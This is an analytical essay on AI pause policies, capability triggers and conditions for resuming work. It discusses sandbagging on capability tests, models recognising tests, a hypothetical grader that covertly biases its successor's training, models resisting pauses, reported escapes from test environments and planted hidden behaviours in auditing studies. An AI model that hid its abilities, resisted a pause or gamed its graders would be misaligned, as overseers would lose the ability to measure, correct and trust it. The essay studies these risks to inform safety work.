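Some later arguments support Hubinger's optimism about capability tests. *The "no sandbagging on checkable tasks" hypothesis*, a post on the EA Forum, proposes that developers can nearly always train a model to do anything it is capable of, provided they can check whether it succeeded and the model isn't wildly superhuman. In the post's example, you don't know how to hack your computer, but only someone who had hacked it could make a blue banana appear on the screen. You can therefore check whether it has been hacked in this way by looking for the banana.

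If the hypothesis is right, it helps with cybersecurity thresholds, because testers can see whether an attack on a test machine worked. It helps less with thresholds for research or weapons advice, where even experts may struggle to judge whether an answer is good. It also doesn't solve exploration hacking, because even if testers can recognise a successful answer, rewarding it has no effect until the model produces one.

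Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* is more cautious. It presents gradient hacking as less of a concern than "more boring failures". For example, a model may do a task better in its own way than by copying people. In RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human participants did. Training them to work like people could make them perform worse.

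A reader of Hubinger's post had raised the same point with the video game Qbert. Reinforcement learning had found a bug that produced huge scores, which a model would not have learned from expert human games. Hubinger agreed that reinforcement learning and training on human examples measure different abilities. For a cybersecurity threshold, developers need to know about such bugs, because an attacker won't care whether people would use a method.

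Another problem with demonstrations is that models may recognise their own writing. A model could imitate people faithfully during training, then underperform once it noticed that the text was its own. Testers could mix human and AI passages unpredictably so that the model can't tell whose words will come next.

Having few tasks is also a problem. In one of the Redwood post's examples, testers have ten dangerous tasks and randomly choose five for training and five for the final test. If a model hides only its ability to collude with other models, there is a 50% chance that collusion is in the final test, so the model is never trained on it directly. The testers would see normal results on nine tasks and a poor result on the tenth, which could simply mean the task is hard.

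Hiding an ability is also hard for the model. If it underperforms on only a few tasks, those results may look odd beside its others or depart from the trend across earlier models, while if it underperforms on many, ordinary training is more likely to remove the habit. A model that hid its research skills in general would have to keep underperforming while a whole company of engineers tried to make it better at research. Unfamiliar abilities, such as fooling a detector that reads the model's internal activity, are easier to hide because nobody knows what score to expect.

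According to the Redwood post, the models of its time could barely reason this way. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) have since shown that models trained to underperform can resist reinforcement learning intended to draw out their abilities, and Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to tell tests from real use. Neither finding means that today's models underperform on purpose, but both make it unwise to assume that a model couldn't.

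Poor testing can miss an ability even when the model isn't hiding it. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argued that evaluations at the time were extremely likely to miss important threats or fail to draw out what a system could do. Testers can compensate by using versions without safety training, or by training a model specifically for the dangerous task. Both methods require close control over the test model, since anyone who stole it would have a more dangerous version than the public one.

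### What a low score is worth

A model could avoid triggering a pause by deliberately underperforming, so a low score is evidence of inability only if the model tried. A high score is still good evidence of ability, whatever the model's aims are.

The effect on a decision can be large. In the earlier example, experts put the chance that a model is Critical at 30 percent, and the developer continues only if that chance is below 5 percent. If a Critical model that tries its best fails the test 10 percent of the time, and a weaker model always fails, then a failure lowers the chance that the model is Critical to 0.03 ÷ 0.73, or about 4 percent, and the developer continues.

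If there is also a 20 percent chance that a Critical model would fail on purpose, it would fail 28 percent of the time overall. After the same failed test, the chance that the model is Critical is then 0.084 ÷ 0.784, or about 11 percent, so the developer should pause.

If work may continue only when the developer can rule out the capability that triggers a pause, doubt about the model's honesty is a reason to stop. This rule is probably the best answer to deliberate underperformance, because the model gains nothing by failing a test that the developer doesn't trust. But if models routinely recognise tests, a strict developer might have to treat almost every low score as inconclusive and pause, and would be under strong pressure to decide that the model had tried after all.

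### Which triggers can a model influence?

The table ranks triggers by how easily the model can influence them, from least to most. The order in the middle is a matter of judgement.

| Trigger | How the model could avoid setting it off |
|---|---|
| Planned training computation | It can't, because it doesn't exist yet |
| Pretraining loss | Interfere with its own training at a very early stage |
| Task test after training on demonstrations | Interfere with that training, or recognise when it is no longer copying people |
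| Observed rate of AI progress | Underperform on many benchmarks over several generations, or slow down the research it does |
| Task test after reinforcement learning | Avoid ever taking the successful action |
| Task test with prompting alone | Give worse answers |
| Incident | Behave well wherever people might notice |

If models that do a large part of a company's research worked less hard, progress would slow down, and a measurement of the rate of progress would correctly show this. The danger is that the models could later work faster than anyone expected. To fake slow progress through its scores, a model would also need other generations of models to underperform consistently.

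Incidents come last in the table because the model's conduct is the trigger. A flawed model that behaves well under observation will never cause a pause this way, which is a strong reason to have capability triggers as well. A developer that relied only on the triggers at the top of the table would be hard to deceive but would often pause at the wrong time.

Developers could combine the triggers, but this reduces the dependence on the model's effort only if either trigger is enough to start a pause. Under that rule, a model that fails a task test on purpose would still be paused when its loss reached the limit, whereas it could prevent the pause if both limits had to be reached. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants to use perplexity alongside other tests, which is compatible with either rule.

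### Would a model want to avoid a pause?

The Redwood post compares a tested model to a prisoner whose warden says, "try to escape so I can see how clever you are". Most people would see at once why they shouldn't try very hard. To hold back for the same reason, a model would need a similar understanding of its situation and a goal that the pause would obstruct. The first condition is becoming easier to meet because developers publish their thresholds, so a model trained on public text may well have learned which abilities would trigger a pause.

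Whether a model has a reason to resist a pause depends on what the developer halts. A model with aims that extend beyond its current task has a reason to avoid being withdrawn from use, because it can't pursue them while nobody is running it. The same model might resist losing its access to the company's computers but accept a halt to its training, because more training could change those aims. A model could also resist a pause without having long-term aims. OpenAI's long-running model got past restrictions while trying to complete its tasks, and a model that is merely persistent might treat a pause as one more restriction to get past.

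Halting work on a successor is different because the existing model can keep running. The model may even benefit from the pause, since a successor might replace it and have different aims. It would then have a reason to reveal dangerous abilities if doing so delayed the next generation. But it would have a reason to hide them if it expected the successor to share its aims, or could ensure that it did. Anthropic considers this possible, and warns that systems widely used inside AI companies may have opportunities to manipulate how their successors are trained and the evidence about whether they are safe.

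Although an unbuilt model can't influence whether a developer builds it, a current model that helps test abilities, write the risk report or run the training software may have some influence over the decision. A developer can reduce that influence by keeping the current model away from those tasks, but people or older models would then have to do more of the work.

A model can also underperform for reasons unrelated to the pause. The Redwood post gives the example of a model trained to be purely helpful that still has some aversion to harmful tasks, and so does badly when testers ask it to help with a weapon. Testers can usually deal with this by including some dangerous tasks earlier in training, where the same aversion would appear and could be removed. That method works poorly against a model that underperforms only on the few tests that matter most to it.

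## Can work resume without judging whether the AI is aligned?

A developer can start a capability-triggered pause without knowing anything about the model's aims. To end the pause, someone has to explain why work that was too risky when it began is acceptable now, and that explanation may depend on whether the model is aligned.

Suppose a company stops work on a model because it can break into well-defended systems. Unless the tests were wrong, the model will still have this ability when the pause ends. So something else must change to justify resuming work, such as the protections around the model or the evidence about what it would do with its skills. Ending a pause too early is also more dangerous than starting one unnecessarily, because it removes the protection rather than just losing time.

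### Four resume conditions

A developer could require any of four things before resuming work: stronger security and containment, proof that the model can't cause the harm, a fixed waiting period, or positive evidence that the model's aims are good.

| Resume condition | What must be true before work continues | Does anyone have to judge the model's aims? |
|---|---|---|
| Security and containment | The protections would prevent serious harm, whoever or whatever attempts it | No, if they would hold against a model with bad aims |
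| Inability | The model couldn't do the harm even if it tried | No, but the test results may depend on its effort |
| Waiting time | A set number of days has passed | No |
| Good aims | The model could do the harm but wouldn't | Yes |

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments a developer might make into a similar set. A developer can argue that its AI is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures are strong enough to prevent one, or that the AI is trustworthy despite being able to cause harm. For much more powerful systems, it might defer to AI advisers that have proved credible, but then it has to judge the advisers' aims instead of the model's. Waiting is not on the list, since it only gives people time to make an argument for safety.

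So a pause can end without a finding about alignment, but that doesn't settle whether the model is safe to use. Following a single flaw through all four conditions helps answer that question.

### A flaw that every alignment test misses

Suppose a developer uses a model to grade its successor's answers during reinforcement learning. When the answers are long and no person has checked them, the model gives slightly higher marks to those whose mistakes are well hidden, so the successor learns to hide its mistakes. Nobody intended this, and the model never mentions it in its written reasoning. The model grades fairly in every alignment test, because the testers use answers whose mistakes they already know.

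The developer then pauses because the model has reached a capability threshold for AI research. The developer takes the model off all work on the successor, which stops the bad grading, although nobody knows it was happening. What happens next depends on the resume condition.

### Security and containment

The developer might resume work once it has locked down the model's weights, cut the research environment off from the internet and begun monitoring everything the model does. Most of the 2026 pauses that have ended did so after changes like these. Such changes don't require a view on whether the model is aligned, and they protect against theft and against breakouts like the one that reached Hugging Face.

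Containment measures do little about a flawed AI grader, because it causes harm through the work its developers have given it. Even if the grader runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment, its scores have to leave the sandbox because the training run uses them.

Restricting the model's work would help more. If the developer let the model return to other tasks but not to grading or writing training data, the flaw couldn't affect the successor. This is the best example of a pause ending safely while a flaw remains undetected. However, the developer has to recognise that grading could lead to harm, and has to be willing to keep doing the restricted work some other way.

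Monitoring depends more on detection than isolation does. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* reports that OpenAI wants the first check shared between companies to measure how well people can monitor a model, but has left open the threshold and how a developer would pass. A misaligned model can be easy to monitor, so passing wouldn't require judging the model's aims. But a monitor can only flag actions that look wrong, and if a model grading work gives an eight where a seven was deserved, the mark looks normal.

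Monitoring has also become harder. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies from dismissed safety employees Korbak, Wang and Balesni, mentions that Korbak had worked on finding the cause of a drop in the monitorability of Astra-class models' written reasoning. A developer that resumed work because it could read one model's reasoning would need to check that it could still read the next model's.

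### Proof of inability

If a pause began because a model has an ability, developers can't end it by showing that the model lacks that ability, unless the alarm was false. False alarms will happen under any policy with a buffer or a "cannot rule out" standard, and better tests can then show that the model is still below the threshold. Developers can also justify resuming work if the harm requires several abilities and the model lacks some of them. For example, a model might be able to write an attack on a company's servers but be unable to hide it from the staff.

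Honest testers could never show that the flawed grader is unable to do its particular harm, because giving one answer a slightly higher mark takes no special skill. But they might wrongly clear the model if they tested for a different harm. For example, if they defined sabotage as planting a hidden weakness in the company's code, the model could try its best, fail, and be allowed to resume grading.

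This is an example of a general objection from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI. MIRI's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* describes how a developer can turn a list of worrying scenarios into warning signs to watch for, and argues that such plans would be "incomplete in potentially fatal ways". MIRI proposes that developers estimate the total risk that an approach poses to society and halt any approach whose risk exceeds its expected benefits. This standard would count dangers that nobody has listed, but it relies heavily on an estimate that nobody yet knows how to make reliably. Two careful companies could therefore apply it to the same model and disagree about whether to stop.

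### Anthropic's two-week wait

Anthropic announced a purely time-based condition on 30 November 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the company will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future AI, and the delay could grow over time. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable ones. CyberScoop describes the wait as an experiment. Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026) notes that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

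A fixed waiting period begins when there is a new frontier model and ends on a set date. The model can't shorten it by behaving well or by doing badly on a test. Of the conditions for resuming work, this one therefore depends least on the AI, but it is also the least connected to whether the model is safe.

How much people learn during the wait depends on how they test the model. Anthropic has given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture what Amodei calls "employee-like access" to its models, so both outsiders and staff could run tests during the two weeks. If they gave the model 30,000 varied tasks and saw no bad behaviour, a standard statistical rule would let them be about 95 percent confident that the true rate on similar tasks is below 1 in 10,000. This would be useful evidence, but a model that went on to do a million such tasks could still misbehave 100 times.

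The result also applies only to tasks like those tested. The flawed grader misbehaves when it marks a successor's answers in a real training run, and the rule keeps it from doing that work for 14 days. The flaw does no harm during that time, but it also has no chance to show. When the model starts grading on the fifteenth day, the harm begins, two weeks later than it would have without the rule. A 90-day wait would delay the harm longer but wouldn't expose the flaw either.

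Testers could close the gap by having the model grade a sample of real, unchecked answers while people carefully mark the same answers by hand. This might well reveal the flaw, and two weeks is long enough for a modest sample. But the flaw would then be found because someone thought to make the comparison, not because work had waited. A rule based only on a date would also let work begin while testers were still investigating a worrying result, so a wait makes more sense as a minimum requirement than as the only one.

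### Evidence of good aims

The developer might instead wait until it has good evidence that the model is aligned. This condition comes closest to what people want to know, but the model in the example has already passed every alignment test. The developer would end the pause with more confidence than under any other condition, and would probably give the model more access because it would have less reason to restrict a model it trusts.

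Evidence about a model's aims can come from its internal workings as well as its behaviour. Anthropic plans to use interpretability, the study of those workings, in its alignment assessments, and to have red teams test its auditing methods. A red team can do this by planting a flaw in a model and seeing whether the auditors find it. If the auditors found nine out of ten planted flaws, that would be evidence that their methods work, but it would be weaker evidence about flaws that arise by accident, because people can only plant the kinds they have thought of.

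A developer that relies on an AI having good aims is relying on its own ability to detect bad ones. Hubinger concluded in 2023 that nobody knew how to detect them reliably by studying a model's internal workings, and later work has not removed the doubt.

### What Anthropic's "strong argument" rests on

The conditions companies have written combine several of these elements. In August 2026, OpenAI explained how it was strengthening its safeguards, grouping the work into research security, monitoring of the models' written reasoning, and alignment research. Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry show more clearly how the mix changes as models become more capable. Anthropic calls for a strong argument at each of four thresholds and lists what each argument would probably need.

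| Threshold | Limits on ability | Restriction, security and monitoring | The model's tendencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known weapons | None listed | Limits on the model's behaviour that are hard to get around, or quick action against misuse, plus precautions against opportunistic theft | None listed |
| New weapons | None listed | Similar measures that hold against well-resourced attackers | None listed |
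| Sabotage by AI | Tests showing that the models can't carry out irreversible sabotage | Separated systems, code review, and monitoring or limits on internal use | Evidence that the models are not inclined to deceive, manipulate or sabotage |
| Automated research | None listed separately | Similar measures to a greater degree, including controls on malicious insiders | Similar evidence to a greater degree |

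The weapons thresholds hardly involve the model's aims. The danger is a person who wants a weapon, and the developer has to show that this person won't get enough help from the model. If the developer is counting on the model to refuse, it needs to know whether the refusals are reliable, but it can test them by attacking the model and can add classifiers that work separately.

An AI's aims matter for the sabotage threshold, where the danger is the AI itself. They matter more as it becomes harder to argue that models are safe because they are incapable of sabotage. Anthropic generally uses "irreversible sabotage" to mean sabotage that nobody notices, so a model that could do damage but would soon be caught might still pass the capability tests.

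Even for more capable models, Anthropic asks for "some combination" of the listed elements, so it doesn't strictly require evidence about tendencies. At the threshold for automated research, it wants an argument that the models were not trained with dangerous goals, deliberately or by accident, or that for some other reason they are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. A developer with good enough containment could make the second argument and leave the question of goals open. This seems sensible while nobody can answer that question well, but the containment would have to hold against a system able to do a whole research team's work. Anthropic intends its controls on insiders to be just as demanding, and they would limit even the chief executive.

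The flawed grader closely fits Anthropic's description of the sabotage threat, which includes systems that can influence, deliberately or not, how their successors are trained. Of the listed measures, separation would be the most likely to help, if the developer kept a model away from its successor's training as well as from sensitive files.

The amount of access matters too. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* presents isolation as the main protection during research, followed by alignment tests and close monitoring for internal deployment, and protection against misuse and misalignment at scale for release. After a pause, a developer could follow the same order by returning a model to a sealed research environment while its aims were still in doubt, and waiting for better evidence before letting staff use it widely.

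### OpenAI's guidelines for continuing a training run

OpenAI's September guidelines set out what the safety documentation for a frontier reinforcement learning run should contain. Their three parts cover technical safeguards, operations and the investigation of misalignment incidents. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

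*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* ("OpenAI Publishes AI Training Safety Guidelines"), an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, describes three technical safeguards: alignment training, containment and monitoring. For alignment training, people and automated systems review the training data, adjust the graders, and repair environments where a model could score highly by cheating. Staff also track whether the model recognises tests and changes its behaviour in response. For containment, they secure the sandbox and its underlying infrastructure, and repeatedly attack both to find weaknesses. They also record what the models do in a form nobody can alter. The monitors should catch nearly all misbehaviour of known types, and training stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.

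The operational part covers how people check the argument. Someone from another team writes a counter-report that looks for holes in the safety documentation and independently assesses the risk, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of research or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the documentation, and any one of them can veto the run. The leaders responsible for training answer for the argument in their performance reviews. Auditors need enough access to verify the argument, and the company needs a plan for pausing every affected run if a new problem, such as a security hole, invalidates it.

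After a serious incident, researchers should look for the cause by experimentally removing parts of the training or rerunning the model from the same point. Employees can ask for the original records and for samples from the misaligned model. OpenAI would publish the conclusions after the investigation and notify affected outsiders as soon as possible.

These guidelines mostly avoid the need for a single verdict that a model is aligned. Alignment training reduces the chance of a flaw, and containment and monitoring limit the damage if there is one. In the example, reviewing the graders gives staff a reasonable chance of finding the bad marking because it directs them to the right place. If staff miss it, the monitors probably will too, since they are built to detect known types of misbehaviour.

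The guidelines would help most if someone discovered the flaw later. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) ("OpenAI Proposes Safety Guidelines for Frontier AI Training") reports that staff should be able to trace everything a misaligned model was used for, including generating data and grading, so that they can remove the effects. The developer could then identify every model trained on the flawed grades, which it might otherwise leave in use after fixing the grader.

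### Does an alignment-based exit only postpone the problem?

The strongest objection to ending a pause on evidence of alignment is that the pause then only adds delay. If a developer can't detect misalignment before the pause, and its methods are no better afterwards, it will clear the same flawed model on the same evidence. A capability trigger can start the pause without anyone detecting the flaw, but the pause protects against the flaw only if the developer detects it before work resumes.

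Defenders reply that the pause shifts the burden of proof about alignment to the developer, much as a "cannot rule out" standard does for ability. Work stays paused until the developer makes its argument, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) presents the safety case as one way to do so. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties a safety case to a given context, so a good case for letting a model answer customers' questions would not justify letting it grade its successor.

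Suppose a model has a 30 percent chance of having a serious flaw, and alignment tests always find two thirds of such flaws and never find the rest. If the model passes, the chance that it is flawed falls to 0.10 ÷ 0.80, or 12.5 percent. A company that continues unless it finds a fault will continue, but one that may continue only when the chance is below 5 percent has to stay paused. Running the same tests again won't help, because they will miss the same flaws.

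That company can end its pause in two ways. It can develop a method that finds about 63 percent of the flaws the old tests miss, which would bring the chance that the model is flawed just below 5 percent. Or it can show that its restrictions would contain even a flawed model, in which case a 12.5 percent chance may be tolerable. Either would be progress, and the pause gives the company a reason to attempt it. CyberScoop reports that Amodei similarly prefers pauses that end when safeguards are ready over limits on computing power, because such pauses reward companies for building safer technology.

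The reply works only if the developer accepts that a clean test result is not enough, because the objection is right if work can resume as soon as the AI passes the existing alignment tests. Nobody knows the real figures that correspond to the 30 percent and the two thirds, so a company eager to resume can choose figures that favor resuming.

Someone must also decide whether the burden of proof has been met, and that is usually the company that wants to continue. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees warned executives about inadequate security months before OpenAI's models escaped their test environments, and that the executives told them the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The counter-reports and vetoes that OpenAI introduced after those escapes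 are a sensible response, but a counter-report is of little use if its author is afraid to be blunt. Wang, one of the three dismissed employees, had co-led OpenAI's safety cases programme. Korbak and colleagues write that their dismissal has made former colleagues afraid to speak, though they acknowledge that other versions of these events are circulating.

Anthropic has gone further in involving outsiders, at least on paper. When a risk report covers models that have crossed the automated research threshold, and the public version leaves out important information, an outside reviewer must comment publicly on the full version. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company and must understand how a model could mislead its testers. However, Anthropic sends them the report up to a week after it goes to the board and asks for comments within 30 days. By then, the chief executive and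 the Responsible Scaling Officer have already made their decision. Anthropic says it will try to move the review earlier. Until it does, a model could resume work on its successor several weeks before any outside reviewer comments on the argument for allowing it.

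## How much protection does a pause give against a flaw nobody has found?

Anthropic's two-week wait would not change the flawed grader, because a trained model's weights stay the same until somebody trains the model again. A pause changes only what people do with the model, so any lasting protection has to come from what they do during the pause.

### Delay, discovery and containment

A pause can delay the harm from a hidden flaw. It can also give people time to find the flaw or to add safeguards that limit the harm even if nobody finds it.

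A pause will almost certainly delay any disaster the flaw would cause, as long as the model is really out of use. If the disaster would have happened in March and the company pauses for six months, it happens in September instead. Six more months of ordinary life are worth having, and people outside the company may use them to strengthen their own defences. But delay alone doesn't make the disaster less likely to happen eventually.

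Finding the flaw would remove the danger if the developer could then repair it. But a pause doesn't always make the flaw easier to find. OpenAI's tests before deployment missed its long-running model's tendency to get around restrictions, and staff learned of it while working with the model. A company that completely withdraws a model loses this source of evidence and has to replace it with deliberate testing. If the company pauses before training a model, staff can only look for flaws in older models and in the planned training process.

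Containment works even if everyone believes the model is sound. Keeping the grader away from its successor's training would have prevented the harm, even though nobody knew about it. But a safeguard has to block the route by which the flaw does damage, and people who don't know about the flaw have to guess the route.

### An illustrative calculation

A small model with invented numbers can illustrate how much each benefit might be worth. Let *p* be the chance that an AI model has a hidden flaw, and *H* the chance that such a flaw leads to a catastrophe if it remains when the company resumes scaling. Let *d* be the monthly rate at which people find such flaws, and *L* the length of the pause in months.

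In a short stretch of time *t*, people find the flaw with probability *dt*, so they miss it with probability 1 − *dt*. The pause contains *L*/*t* such stretches, so the probability that they miss it in all of them is (1 − *dt*) to the power *L*/*t*, which approaches exp(−*dL*) as the stretches get shorter. If the developer always fixes a flaw once someone finds it, the remaining risk is *p* × *H* × exp(−*dL*).

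Suppose *p* is 0.10, *H* is 0.30 and *d* is 0.05. This value of *d* means a little under a 5 percent chance of finding the flaw in any given month.

| Case | Calculation | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | 0.10 × 0.30 | 3.00% |
| Half a month | 3.00% × exp(−0.025) | 2.93% |
| Six months | 3.00% × exp(−0.3) | 2.22% |
| 24 months | 3.00% × exp(−1.2) | 0.90% |
| Six months, but no method can find half of such flaws | Half of 3.00% plus half of 2.22% | 2.61% |
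| Six months, but people miss the trigger a quarter of the time | A quarter of 3.00% plus three quarters of 2.22% | 2.42% |
| New safeguards halve *H*, and nobody finds the flaw | 0.10 × 0.15 | 1.50% |
| Six months, and new safeguards halve *H* | 1.50% × exp(−0.3) | 1.11% |

At this rate of discovery, a pause of half a month, about the length of Anthropic's wait, hardly changes the risk. Halving the risk through discovery alone would take about 14 months. A half-month pause would halve it only if *d* were about 1.4, which means a 75 percent chance of finding the flaw within a month.

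If no method can find half of the flaws, even an endless search only lowers the risk from 3 percent to 1.5 percent. Pauses also protect less if developers measure ability poorly and miss the trigger, because then no pause takes place and the full 3 percent remains. With both problems, a six-month pause leaves a risk of 2.71 percent.

In the table, containment alone reduces the risk more than a six-month pause does, but less than a 24-month one. It does better than the shorter pause partly because it works immediately and doesn't depend on *d*, and partly because the calculation assumes that the safeguards halve *H*. Nobody knows how to check that assumption for an unidentified flaw. The safeguards also have to stay in place after work resumes, while a repaired flaw needs much less attention.

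### What the calculation leaves out

People find the easy flaws first, so the rate of discovery should fall as a pause goes on. Suppose half of all flaws have a discovery rate of 0.09 and the other half 0.01, which still averages 0.05. After six months the risk is 2.29 percent, close to the earlier figure. After 24 months it is 1.35 percent instead of 0.90 percent, because most of the remaining flaws are hard to find. The formula therefore probably overstates how much long pauses reduce the risk.

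The formula also assumes that every flaw found is fixed. If one repair in five fails, the six-month figure rises from 2.22 to 2.38 percent. A failed repair can do more harm if it hides the problem. Training a model against observed cheating may push it towards cheating that is harder to see, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.) The staff would then count the flaw as fixed and resume work with more confidence.

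A company also trains more than one model. If each of five generations carries a separate 3 percent risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 14 percent. With a six-month pause each time, it is still about 11 percent. The ideal pause Karnofsky described in *We're not ready* (2023) would address this because it would be repeated. It would end when people could see how to go a little further with negligible catastrophic risk, and start again before they went beyond that point. Karnofsky thought the right total time spent paused, or alternating between small steps and pauses, might be decades.

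The calculation leaves out the possibility that a pause could speed up the search for flaws, which would make it more protective. The formula depends only on the product of *d* and *L*, so three months of searching at double the rate achieve as much as six months at the ordinary rate. Anthropic is moving staff to safety work during its current delay. If such a move doubled *d*, a six-month pause would leave 1.65 percent. A developer that stops work but assigns nobody to look for flaws may get no reduction.

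### How quickly do people find hidden flaws?

Nobody can estimate *d* at present. To do so, researchers would need to know when each flaw arose and when somebody found it, and to account for flaws that are still hidden. Lists of known flaws leave these out, so an average from one would make discovery look faster than it is.

Experiments with planted flaws avoid this problem, because the researchers know what is there. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of an openly available model to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, and then trained them not to admit it. The behaviours include flattery and a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Another, which is close to the grader example, is building weaknesses into the scoring rules the model writes for training other AI systems.

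An AI investigator then examined each model 16 times with each set of tools, ending every run with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The investigator succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs using ordinary conversation alone, and in 58 percent with the best tool. That tool used another AI to write many varied pieces of text, which the model then continued outside its usual chat format.

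Success depended heavily on how a model had acquired its behaviour. Across all the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3 percent of runs on the easiest group, which had learned from documents describing the behaviour. It succeeded in 22.2 percent of runs on the hardest group, which had learned from examples of the behaviour and been trained more strongly not to confess. On that group, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

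These figures can't be turned directly into a value for *d*, because repeated runs are not independent. A run is short, and a developer could do thousands of them during a pause. If every run had an independent 22.2 percent chance of success, ten runs would find the behaviour 92 percent of the time. But some behaviours are much harder for a given method to find, so repeating the method mostly finds the same kinds of flaw again. In ordinary conversation, the investigator identified a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of agreeing with mistaken users in only 17 of 64.

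Changing the method can help much more. In one group of models, the investigator noticed a bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs when it could only hold conversations, and in 8 of 16 with a tool that picks out concepts in the model's internal activity. In another case, the investigator had the right evidence but failed to understand it. One model wrote programs that only appeared to work, by building in the answers to the known tests. A tool pointed to features connected with competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

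Real auditors would have a harder task in at least one respect, because they wouldn't know whether a new model had anything to find. The investigator knew that each model had a planted behaviour, and the researchers could check its ten guesses against the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues add that the narrow training used to plant a behaviour may leave clearer traces than a flaw that develops by accident. They also expect further work on the tools to improve the results, so the figures aren't an upper limit on what auditors could achieve.

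An error at Anthropic shows how long an accidental fault can last even when it is easy to find. Anthropic disclosed in its *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) that its scoring system had access to the written reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview in about 8 percent of training episodes. A model that earns points for its reasoning may learn to write reasoning that looks good, and people who monitor it can then no longer trust what they read. The same error had affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and nobody had noticed it for a long time.

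Redwood Research suggests that someone could have caught the error in a few hours by reading 100 random samples of what the scoring system received. If 8 percent of all samples showed the error, the chance that none of those 100 did would be about 1 in 4,000. Whoever read them would still have had to know that the reasoning was not supposed to be there. A previous error of the same kind affected fewer than 1 in 10,000 samples, so a check of 100 would have had at most a 1 percent chance of including an affected sample.

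So the more widespread error probably persisted because nobody looked for it, and a pause would have helped only if somebody had used the time to look. It was the kind of fault in the training process that people could find during a pause, though there is no proof that it gave any of the models bad aims. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists other errors that the company disclosed in August, such as training directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run. These disclosures show that Anthropic finds and reports mistakes, but nobody can tell from them how many it has yet to find.

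Anthropic was more confident about Mythos Preview, concluding that the model "does not possess any unknown propensities that would increase alignment risk", as quoted in another Redwood Research post. Anthropic argued that its assessment would probably have detected coherent misalignment in the model. If that is right, *p* is small for models with consistent bad aims. The argument applies much less well to a narrow bad habit like the grader's. Three days after publishing the update, Anthropic clarified that red-teamers had attacked only one key component of its monitoring system.

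The figure of 0.05 is therefore only an example. The true rate could be many times higher if the flaw appears in 8 percent of samples and someone reads them, or close to zero if the flaw appears only in situations nobody thinks to test.

### What a pause cannot cover

A capability trigger does not prevent harm that a model can cause while it is still below the threshold. Campos (2023), in *Responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong*, wanted independent forecasters to estimate the yearly chance that a catastrophic accident would happen before a model triggered the tests for Anthropic's next safety level. Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, had just given a rough answer to a similar question, putting the chance that Anthropic's threshold would trigger before an irreversible catastrophe at "well over 90%". That is encouraging, but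 it could still leave a chance of several percent that the pause would come too late.

Lesser harms can happen well below any capability threshold. A model doesn't need dangerous skills to flatter people or make lonely users depend on it, and the damage grows with the number of users. Developers didn't design their thresholds to catch these harms, so a company could have an excellent pause policy and still release such a model to millions of people.

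Some dangers have no threshold for triggering a pause. Bengio and colleagues found that most company frameworks concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomous behaviour, with less emphasis on risks such as unlawful surveillance. Hubinger addressed this problem in *RSPs are pauses done right*, arguing that most dangerous abilities should rise together, so a developer could measure a few as a warning for the rest. Developers could also check whether the abilities do rise together, and change course if they don't.

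This is a good answer for abilities that depend on general skill. A model that can't plan a long cyberattack probably can't plan a takeover either. The answer is weaker when the harm depends on access, as it did for the grader, which only needed somebody to give it the job. Campos added that abilities can interact. A model with moderate skill at both hacking and persuasion might be more dangerous than its separate test results suggest.

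A pause also does not cover models that stay in use. ChatGPT kept running during OpenAI's September halt, so any hidden flaw in its models would have remained in use. Anthropic's training error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 as well as Mythos Preview, so pausing work on Mythos Preview alone would have done nothing about the other two. Redwood Research points out that if developers use text from the affected models to start training a new one, the new model may partly inherit their tendency to leave things out of their written reasoning.

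All of these gaps have the same effect in the calculation as a missed trigger. If a quarter of the total risk comes from flaws that the pause doesn't reach, the risk remaining after six months of searching is again 2.42 percent.

### The 2023 debate over scaling policies

In October 2023, a few weeks after Anthropic published its first responsible scaling policy, AI safety researchers argued about whether such policies would reduce risk by much. They agreed on more than the titles of their posts suggest. METR, which had helped develop the idea, expected high-quality policies to reduce the risk of catastrophe significantly if most developers adopted them, but it also expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. The researchers disagreed mainly about whether the policies were a good start or a misleading one.

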